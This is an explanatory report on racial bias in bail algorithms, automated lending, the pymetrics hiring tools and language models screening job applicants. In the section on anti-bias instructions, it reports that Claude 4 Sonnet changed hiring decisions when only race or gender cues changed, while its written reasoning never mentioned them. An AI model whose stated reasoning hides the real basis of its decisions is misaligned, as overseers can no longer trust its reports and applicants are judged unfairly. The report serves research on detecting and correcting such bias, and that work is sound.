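Almost all of the model's gap comes from people who would commit misconduct, because it released far more of the white ones. Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, its gap was smaller than the judges', and Arnold and colleagues could distinguish it from zero only at lower release rates. Someone who worries mainly about jailing harmless people because of their race would therefore have no reason to prefer these judges to the model, but someone who also objects to giving white offenders more chances would prefer the judges.

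A low figure on this measure can also result from poor predictions. A court that released 73% of defendants by lottery would have no gap. Arnold and colleagues found that judges had less precise information about Black defendants' risk, which reduced the measured gap.

In this case, though, the model had the larger gap without predicting better overall. The same estimates imply that about 220 of every 1,000 defendants would be released and then commit misconduct under either the judges or the model, with a margin of error of roughly 20, which is hard to reconcile with a reduction of a quarter. The studies differ in what they count as misconduct and in how they fill in the missing outcomes, so a court should not assume that any model trained on bail records will outperform its judges. The same economists later built a corrected model that had no gap, so the gap is not a fixed property of algorithms.

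### Automated lending

During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program lent money to small businesses through private lenders. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders didn't need to predict who would repay, but they still chose whom to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that financial technology companies that processed applications automatically made more than half of the loans to Black-owned businesses but less than a fifth of all the programme's loans.

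The economists checked whether the results could be explained by Black business owners preferring to apply online. They found that traditional banks that automated their processing during the programme then lent more to Black-owned businesses. They also used data from a platform that distributed similar applications among lenders more or less at random. Black applicants were less likely to get any loan when the platform sent them to a conventional lender. According to Howell and colleagues, differences in application behaviour, existing banking relationships, business performance and fraud cannot fully explain the results.

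Human prejudice seems to be part of the explanation, because Black-owned businesses relied on automated lenders most in areas with high racial animus. But automation also made small loans worth processing and let banks serve distant customers, which would have helped many Black-owned businesses even if every loan officer had been fair. This software checked and processed forms but did not score anyone's risk, so it had little opportunity to learn from biased records.

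In 2018 and 2019, US lenders turned down about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* compared these decisions with the recommendations of government underwriting systems, which assess risk without using race. The systems also approved minority applicants less often, since those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Such risk factors explained most of the gap in the lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. At least part of that remainder was due to risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly.

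The human lenders' decisions were therefore close to those of the race-blind software, which is good evidence that few loan officers overrode it out of prejudice. This is not evidence that Black and white applicants who would have repaid were equally likely to get a mortgage, because the software could use a credit score that understates how reliably some Black borrowers repay. A loan officer who followed the software would make the same mistake.

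Automation has done less to reduce ethnic gaps in mortgage interest rates. Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers who posed the same credit risk to the lender. The gap was about the same at online and traditional lenders for loans backed by the large government-sponsored mortgage companies, but smaller online for some government-insured loans. Lenders can use a pricing model to charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around, even without data on their ethnicity.

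### Judges who override a risk score

Most courts that use an algorithm leave the final decision to a judge, hoping the judge will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges do so in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score.

A judge might override the score simply because they want to release more people than it recommends. To separate this preference from skill, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. If the defendants a judge releases commit more misconduct than those the algorithm would have released, the judge is worse at choosing whom to release. As in New York, they estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from lenient judges.

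On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The skilled and less skilled judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, though the skilled ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information in the file similarly, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The less skilled judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested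 for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

Human oversight can reduce errors, but the findings of Angelova and colleagues give courts little reason to expect this from a typical judge. A court could track judges' overrides for long enough to identify the better judges, and give only them much freedom to depart from the algorithm's score. That policy would be awkward to introduce because it means telling most judges to follow the algorithm.

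### Scores that change how people judge

A risk score can also affect decisions by changing what people pay attention to. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated decisions about bail and about government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate. In the bail cases, it also made participants more sensitive to differences in risk when deciding whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, seeing the score made participants more cautious and reduced the amount of aid by 8.3%. More accurate predictions can thus lead to less equal decisions if people start to neglect other considerations, such as the harm jail does to defendants.

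In an earlier experiment, Green and Chen found that the score raised people's estimates of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

Real judges can also respond unevenly to risk estimates. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about an offender's crime, record and social background, and some also received a risk estimate. The estimate reduced the probability of a prison sentence for affluent offenders from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. The experiment varied class, so it applies to ethnicity only by analogy. More direct evidence comes from Kentucky, where a law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for moderate-risk Black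 defendants than for similar white defendants.

Psychologists use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it in an experiment with 904 members of the public in the Netherlands. Participants were more likely to follow a negative assessment when the person assessed belonged to a stereotyped minority. Whether the assessment came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem is not specific to software.

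When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the effect did not appear. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials wary. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities, partly because it used a discriminatory risk model. This explanation is plausible but untested, and officials may also behave differently from the public.

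### The pymetrics data

Outsiders can rarely see how hiring software treats real applicants across many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records obtained from pymetrics, which screened applicants for other companies. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

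Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, 42% of applications scored too low to be recommended, and employers receiving thousands of applications probably rejected most of the low-scoring ones without reading them.

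The games contain no names, addresses or work histories, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. Across all applications from people who reported their race, the results look fairly even. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applications. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that can prompt scrutiny.

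But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide large differences. Suppose a bank's model recommends 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants, while a warehouse's model recommends 65% and 55%. If each group sends half its applications to each employer, the pooled rates are 52.5% and 57.5%, a ratio of 0.91, even though the ratio at the bank is 0.67.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position, counting it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

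| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most recommended group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

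The percentages are adjusted for false positives from testing hundreds of positions. Without that adjustment, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. The adjusted figures for Hispanic and white applicants were below 1%. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers could not test many positions and probably undercounted those with adverse impact.

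A model that was balanced in its developers' tests can still be unbalanced in use, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those in the test data. That could explain why the company's precautions fell short, though the study does not establish the cause. Adverse impact also does not prove unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well the applicants would have done the job, so they could not calculate error rates or say whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

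For the same reason, the data don't show whether human recruiters would have been fairer. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study for general readers, says that the tools "increase racial bias", but nobody knows whom the same employers would have chosen without them. The nearest human figure comes from Kline and colleagues' experiment, which found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. The two percentages measure different things, because that experiment compared equally qualified applicants, while the pymetrics figure includes any differences in how the groups played the games.

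### The same people rejected everywhere

When many employers use one company's models, the same applicants could also fail with all of them. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so a second employer's model usually used the same results. Sometimes the model was also the same, because 42 models served more than one employer.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate, about 3% would have been. Of those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.1% if each position had independently rejected half its applicants. That 4% is only about 21 of 522 people. About 84% of all applicants applied to just one position.

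To see what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But people tend to apply for similar jobs. When the simulated applicants chose among positions that attracted overlapping groups of applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

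For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which 108 large companies made their own decisions. The number of applicants who heard from no company was close to what would be expected by chance. Among applicants with 15 applications, for example, 1.9% heard from no company, compared with an expected 1.6%.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and deliberately made them about equally attractive, so none was weak enough for every sensible employer to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent recruiters who were good at spotting it would often reject the same people. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening software as well. The pymetrics data show that applicants to several employers were not getting independent chances, but not how much of that came from the employers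 sharing a vendor and how much from real differences between applicants. The study also doesn't report whether Black applicants were more likely than others to fail everywhere.

### Is software easier to correct than people?

Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the 2004 résumé experiment and the study of the hospital cost model, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He and Marianne Bertrand had to send out thousands of invented résumés to detect discrimination by employers, and they still could not say which managers were responsible or how to change them. Researchers traced the hospital model's bias to its label and helped the company replace that label.

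The pymetrics simulation also illustrates the advantage. It would be impractical to ask 495 hiring managers to assess the same 939 people, and managers who agreed would know they were being watched. A deterministic model always produces the same score from the same inputs, so a researcher can change one input and attribute any change in the score to it.

Critics reply that outsiders can seldom use this advantage. COMPAS draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables. *Psychological AI* notes that outsiders do not even know what type of formula it uses, because the formula is a trade secret. ProPublica could test COMPAS's ratings only because Florida's public records laws gave it access to them and to the court files. The researchers who studied pymetrics depended on a voluntary agreement with the company. The company could not veto their findings, but their access ended in December 2025 and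 they had to delete the data within 24 hours. They worry that publishing such results will make other vendors less willing to share.

Secrecy is a serious objection to how companies sell these tools, but legislators can address it by requiring vendors to hand over their models and records. No law can make a recruiter's reasoning available for testing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest compulsory access for researchers, as the European Union already requires of very large online platforms. The details of such laws matter. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software under a law it passed in 2021, but employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers them. The city's example of how to calculate impact ratios also appears to pool data from several employers, and pooling hid the adverse impact in the pymetrics data.

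Another objection is that a mistake in a widely used model affects everyone it scores, as the hospital model's label did for patients across the United States, while a prejudiced manager affects only the people who apply to one office. Correcting the model helps just as many people, so scale makes early testing more valuable. Scale alone is not a reason to prefer human decisions, because thousands of managers who share a stereotype can do as much harm, and somebody would have to correct them one at a time.

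The strongest argument against every company using the same model is that it removes second chances. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination was concentrated in a minority of large employers, so a Black applicant whom one company ignores has a fair chance elsewhere. If every company used one model with a bias against Black applicants, that applicant would face the same bias everywhere.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that uniform screening does not reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether employers share a single ranking or use 90 different ones. Nor does an applicant rejected by one employer have to be rejected by all, since the runner-up for the first job ranks first for the next. Whether a shared ranking is more likely to exclude a whole ethnic group depends on the rankings available.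 If every ranking puts some group at the bottom, a single ranking is certain to exclude one, while a mixture might not. If no ranking puts a whole group at the bottom, a single ranking cannot exclude one, but a mixture still could by chance.

They accept a different argument for variety, which is that many independent rankings can together pick better candidates than one equally accurate ranking. Combining the rankings into one would preserve much of this benefit, if employers could do this in practice. They also think a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the algorithm directly determines who gets hired.

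Their reasoning is sound about the total number of people without work, but less reassuring about ethnicity, where it matters who those people are. A shared model with a moderate bias against Black applicants would seldom exclude all of them, but it would put each of them at a disadvantage in every application. If employers with the same average bias decided separately, the disadvantage would be small at some of them. Replacing their separate decisions with one model helps Black applicants only if the model is less biased than the employers were on average, and checking this requires data on both.

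## Language models judging job applicants, compared with people

Each pymetrics model learned from examples of an employer's current staff in one role. When an employer pastes a CV into a general language model and asks whether to interview the applicant, without supplying such examples, the answer depends on two earlier stages of training that did not involve the employer. In the first, the model learns to predict text, some of which contains people's stereotypes. In the second, called post-training or alignment, the developer trains it on selected examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive replies.

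A researcher therefore has no single label, such as an arrest or a medical bill, to check for errors. The two training stages can also bias a model in opposite directions. It might learn from its pretraining text that employers prefer white applicants, and then learn in post-training to favor non-white applicants.

Some developers release a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten such pairs as part of a test of 29 models. They generated candidates for 177 US occupations, described their qualifications and stated their race explicitly. Post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates over otherwise identical white candidates from about 2% to 10%.

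Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything in the application, and qualifications explained almost none of their choices, so the small racial gap at that stage is not evidence of fairness. Post-training raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%, and the weight on being Black by 413%. Most of the growth in the racial gap could therefore come from the models becoming more sensitive to the application as a whole, with some extra weight on race.

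Wang and colleagues compared the finished models with human employers. In past correspondence experiments, employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates. The finished models gave Black candidates 9% more. But the employers usually had to infer race from a name, while the models were told it, and a stated race may more strongly trigger whatever a model learned about discrimination in post-training.

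### Fourteen models and the same résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test closer to the experiments on employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Each of 14 models judged all 24,024 pairs, one applicant at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

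| Model | Whom the model favoured | Gap in callback rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White-coded names | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black-coded names | 3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black-coded names | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B | Black-coded names | 1.04 each |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-4o-mini | Black-coded names | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini-2.5-flash | Black-coded names (weaker evidence) | 0.40 and 0.37 |
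| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini | Neither | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo dates from May 2023, and the other 13 models date from 2024 to April 2026. The evidence for Grok and Gemini is weaker because their gaps are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

In an experiment by Kline and colleagues, large US employers contacted Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than white applicants, which is almost the same gap as GPT-3.5-turbo's. Gao and colleagues use a figure of 1.6 points, adjusted for employer and occupation. Most of the later models had smaller gaps than the employers, in the opposite direction, while Llama-3.1-8B had a larger one. The comparison is rough, because a two-point gap matters more when few applicants get a callback.

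The average gap also doesn't show how often a name changed the decision. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, choosing the white-coded name in 953 and the Black-coded name in 443. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it chose the Black-coded name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white-coded name in about 1,460. So many applicants in each group lost an interview because of their name, but most of those losses cancel out in the average. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs. An auditor who looked only at the average gap would miss most of the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B.

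Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one older model. Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues tested a few models in 2023 and found no detectable racial bias, though the résumés they used also differed in quality, which makes a small effect of race harder to detect. The evidence about models since 2024 is much stronger, because 13 models from eight developers either favor the same group or show no clear gap.

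The test is also narrower than real screening. The models saw a summary of each applicant rather than a CV, and answered in one word with any reasoning switched off. An employer may instead ask for a score, a ranking or a suggested salary.

### Different questions, different gaps

Which applicants a model favours can depend on the question it is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 realistic résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. Five models, playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary for each version, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment.

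Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1% to 3%, in both roles and within every ethnic group. Management jobs were only slightly more common in the job lists for men. Yet most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' test advanced women more often than men. An employer that tested only callbacks could conclude that a model favours women, and then use the same model to set lower salaries for them. Part of the salary gap came from the résumés' wording, which described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". The name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable.

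Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent across models than those between men and women, and they are harder to interpret. Each version ended with a sentence about the applicant's affiliations, such as membership of an ethnic professional society, and some of these might look like relevant experience. Four models asked to identify the applicant's group recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time but the white versions only 8% of the time, usually answering that they could not tell. The comparison is therefore closer to one between applicants whose ethnicity was indicated and applicants whose ethnicity was not.

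Earlier name-swap studies also disagree. Keita and colleagues cite one in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes another in which models rated women and people of colour above white men. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested a different kind of model, which ranks résumés by how closely their text resembles a job advertisement. It favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. An employer can't rely on a published audit to predict how its own software will behave unless the model and the task are the same.

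### Anti-bias instructions and realistic vacancies

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that a sentence telling a model not to consider race or gender removed nearly all bias from simple test decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the request is more like one an employer would make.

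The researchers used four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With a plain request, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, copied from the public careers pages of companies such as Meta and General Motors. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points, several times the average for human employers, and every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

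Meta's text praised diversity, which could have explained the direction of the gap, but removing those phrases made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer would find it hard to guess which changes to a request are harmless.

Reading a model's reasoning did not help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the indication of the applicant's race or gender was changed. Neither appeared in its written reasoning. To detect the bias, an employer would have to swap the names on résumés and test the model with its own vacancies and instructions.

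Nobody has established why the gaps favour Black applicants. Post-training is the likeliest cause, based on the paired comparison by Wang and colleagues. They also found that post-training made models give Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, but penalise them more when work experience was missing. Both patterns resemble statistical discrimination by human employers. Giving more credit could be accurate if Black applicants had overcome greater obstacles to reach the same position, much as a corrected bail model gives less weight to a prior conviction. But none of these experiments recorded how well people did the job, so the adjustment could equally be a mistake, and either way a model whose answer changes with the applicant's name is not ignoring ethnicity.

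### Editing the model's picture of the applicant

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v, which it recalculates at every layer of its network. The researchers compared the average lists for text about Black and white people and calculated the direction u, of length 1, that separates them. The product v·u measures how far a piece of text lies along that direction. If b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the edit replaces v with

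v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the averages along this direction are 3 for Black-associated text and 1 for white-associated text, the edit sets every applicant's value to the midpoint, 2, and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every word.

On four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, which hiding names would have left in place. Before the edit, résumés that mentioned an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, did better than those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of that advantage. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

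Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short artificial scenarios, and the edit still worked on real résumés. That is a better result than with the X-ray models, where suppressing demographic information often failed to carry over to another hospital. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company renting a closed model over the internet does not have, so only the developer could make the edit. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants, without detailed job descriptions.

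### Real applicants with their names removed

All of these experiments compare fictional applicants who are identical except for their apparent ethnicity. Real applicants from different ethnic groups have different résumés on average, so a model can treat identical applicants alike and still select the groups at unequal rates.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, tested nine language models on about 10,000 real applications from people who had reported their race or gender. They removed names, locations and contact details, and told the models not to judge anyone by race. They then counted an applicant as selected if the model's score was at or above its median. Because many applicants tied at the median, more than half could pass. These are some of the selection rates:

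| Applicants | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Match Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| White | 68.5% | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Hispanic | 71.7% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| Black | 65.9% | 53.7% | 66.3% |
| Native American | 59.3% | 46.2% | 66.9% |

GPT-4o selected Native American applicants at 0.77 times the rate of Asian applicants. Each of the nine models' lowest impact ratio was between 0.64 and 0.81, and all but one fell below the 0.8 threshold that can prompt scrutiny. Black applicants did slightly worse than white applicants with both language models in the table, although GPT-4o had favoured Black applicants in Karvonen and Marks's name tests. These results are compatible because a model can give a Black applicant a small advantage over an identical white applicant while rewarding qualifications that fewer Black applicants have. Whether the lower rates are unfair depends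 on whether those qualifications matter for the job.

The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score, the product in the last column. Match Score's lowest racial impact ratio was 0.957, and they report that it also predicted success better than any language model. They counted applicants as successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Human recruiters make those decisions, so the test measures agreement with recruiters, and Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data. The selection rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on who was counted as successful. They are good evidence that removing names from résumés does not make a language model select ethnic groups at equal rates, and that a developer who works to equalize the rates can get much closer.

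### Dialect and coded wording

Developers have had good reason to address bias based on names and stated races, which are obvious signs of ethnicity. Dialect is a less obvious sign. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and found that the models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. Keita and colleagues cite the study as a case in which instructions to be fair hid bias only at the surface. A model could therefore describe Black people favorably when they were explicitly mentioned and still rate a person lower for writing in African American English.

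Those models are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model would do with the same text. Later, related tests have had mixed results. The college experiment by Karvonen and Marks also used an indirect clue to ethnicity, but there the clue helped Black applicants. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, however, found in 2025 that models which passed explicit tests of bias still relied on stereotypes when they compared two candidates. Dialect rarely appears in a CV, but it could matter more as employers start using models to assess recorded interviews.

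The wording of a job advertisement can also trigger bias. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 pairs of advertisements for the same jobs. One version in each pair promised equal opportunity, while the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six small models rated how strongly they would recommend each job to candidates who differed only in their stated race. The second version substantially lowered the scores of non-white candidates.

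These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on an ordinary computer. The finding is a reason not to assume that every recent model favours minority applicants. It may also matter in practice, because a small company that wants to keep applicants' data on its own machines might well choose a model of this size.

### Four invented ethnic groups

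Developers can train a model to avoid known stereotypes, but a model that remembers its past decisions could form new ones. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of an imaginary city whose residents belong to four ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job becomes vacant and one member of each group applies. The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

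The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how far each player sorted the groups into different classes. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in each class, the group's entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

A group's entropy is 2 when its hires are spread evenly across the job classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, so it ranges from 0 if every group is spread evenly to 2 if each group is confined to one class. It is 1 if every group is split equally between two classes. Random choices give an index of 0.25, because each group has only about ten hires and they rarely divide evenly.

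| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The human figure comes from 200 American online workers, who received a bonus for successful hires. They sorted the groups far more than chance would, and the models sorted them even more. Newer and larger models sorted them more than their predecessors did, despite scoring better on a standard test of bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku.

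The groups ended up in different jobs from one game to the next, so the models' prejudices came from early luck, not from the invented names. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, hiring another Tufa doctor looks like a safe choice, and the player never finds out that a Weki doctor would have done as well. A failure has the opposite effect. Tech Brew gives the example of a model that stopped hiring a group as doctors after one of its members did badly, and hired them as janitors instead. Similarly, police who patrol only where they have already recorded crime keep recording it there and miss crime elsewhere.

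This sorting did not reduce success in the game, because any way of choosing would have succeeded 90% of the time. The models were told only to make successful hires, so nothing in the task rewarded spreading the jobs around. Their conclusions were no better in another version where the groups really did differ, each having a 90% chance of success at one class of job and between 75% and 85% at the others. After playing that version, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds did not help.

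Wu and colleagues then replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted the groups heavily into different jobs, with indices between 1.21 and 1.52, but now in much the same way every time. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly reproducing existing stereotypes. Both models favoured Black applicants in some of the name tests, so a model can favour a Black applicant when deciding whether to interview someone for a given job, and still steer Black applicants towards lower-status jobs when it has several to fill.

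### Making the model try other groups

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Making the models' answers more random had little effect, and asking them to reason first usually had little effect either. Telling them to be fair sometimes helped. Cutting hires' chance of success to 10% reduced the sorting by giving the models more failures to learn from, but it would be impractical for employers to arrange for most of their hires to fail.

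A diversity bonus worked best. For each hire, the player earned an extra

1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that class of job)

so the first Tufa doctor earned a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted the groups less than random assignment would, and less than people who received the same offer. Gemini was the exception.

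The bonus is large, though. Once a player has hired three people from one group as doctors, hiring a fourth earns a quarter of a point, while hiring the first from another group earns a full point. That difference of 0.75 would outweigh any gap in the chance of success smaller than 75 percentage points. In effect, the bonus rewards the model mainly for taking the groups in turn, and only secondarily for success. It has the same weakness as demographic parity, and when Wu and colleagues gave each group one class of job it really was best at, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. A smaller bonus that shrank as the model learned more might preserve more of the benefit, but they did not test one.

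Giving the models relevant facts about each person also helped. In a version about resettling refugees in Canadian cities, adding applicants' ages and education lowered the average index by 0.70. Most models then came close to random assignment, while Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. Adding hair colour and tattoos helped less. Sorting would probably be weaker in real recruitment than in the game, because real applications contain far more relevant information than an invented ethnic label and employers seldom learn within seconds whether a hire was good. Sorting remains a risk when software keeps a record of past hires and has little else to distinguish applicants, as with entry-level jobs that attract many similar candidates.

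### Recruiters who follow a biased model

Most employers say that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protects against AI bias by asking 528 people to screen résumés using simulated AI recommendations that favoured some races over others. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate.

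Most judges in the courts that Angelova and colleagues studied had the opposite problem and made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. Both problems arise because people often can't tell which recommendations are wrong. A recruiter who sees one applicant at a time, with a sensible-sounding explanation that never mentions race, sees no sign of bias. This kind of bias shows up only when somebody compares many decisions or swaps the applicants' names.

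Human involvement can still help if people do more of the work themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared hand searches by recruiters, automatic matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The lists recruiters made by hand were fairer to women and men than the automatic ones, and more deliberation made them fairer still. The study did not examine ethnicity, where human recruiters have a worse record in the experiments with employers. But it suggests that a recruiter who searches for candidates independently protects an employer against bias better than one who approves a list a model has already drawn up.

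## Correcting a model for ethnicity: methods, the Amsterdam trial and the law

An organisation that finds an ethnic gap in its model's results can try to correct the model instead of relying on staff to catch its mistakes. Developers can intervene in three places: the training data, the objective that the model is trained to meet, and the thresholds applied to its scores. (Language models can also be given written instructions or have their internal numbers edited.)

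### Data, objective and thresholds

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. In the version developed by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, the developer sorts the training data by group and label, and gives each person the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

Suppose a city has records of 1,000 past investigations of benefit claims, 500 from each of two groups:

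| | Investigators found a problem | Investigators found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 people, weight 0.83 | 200 people, weight 1.25 |
| Group B | 200 people, weight 1.25 | 300 people, weight 0.83 |

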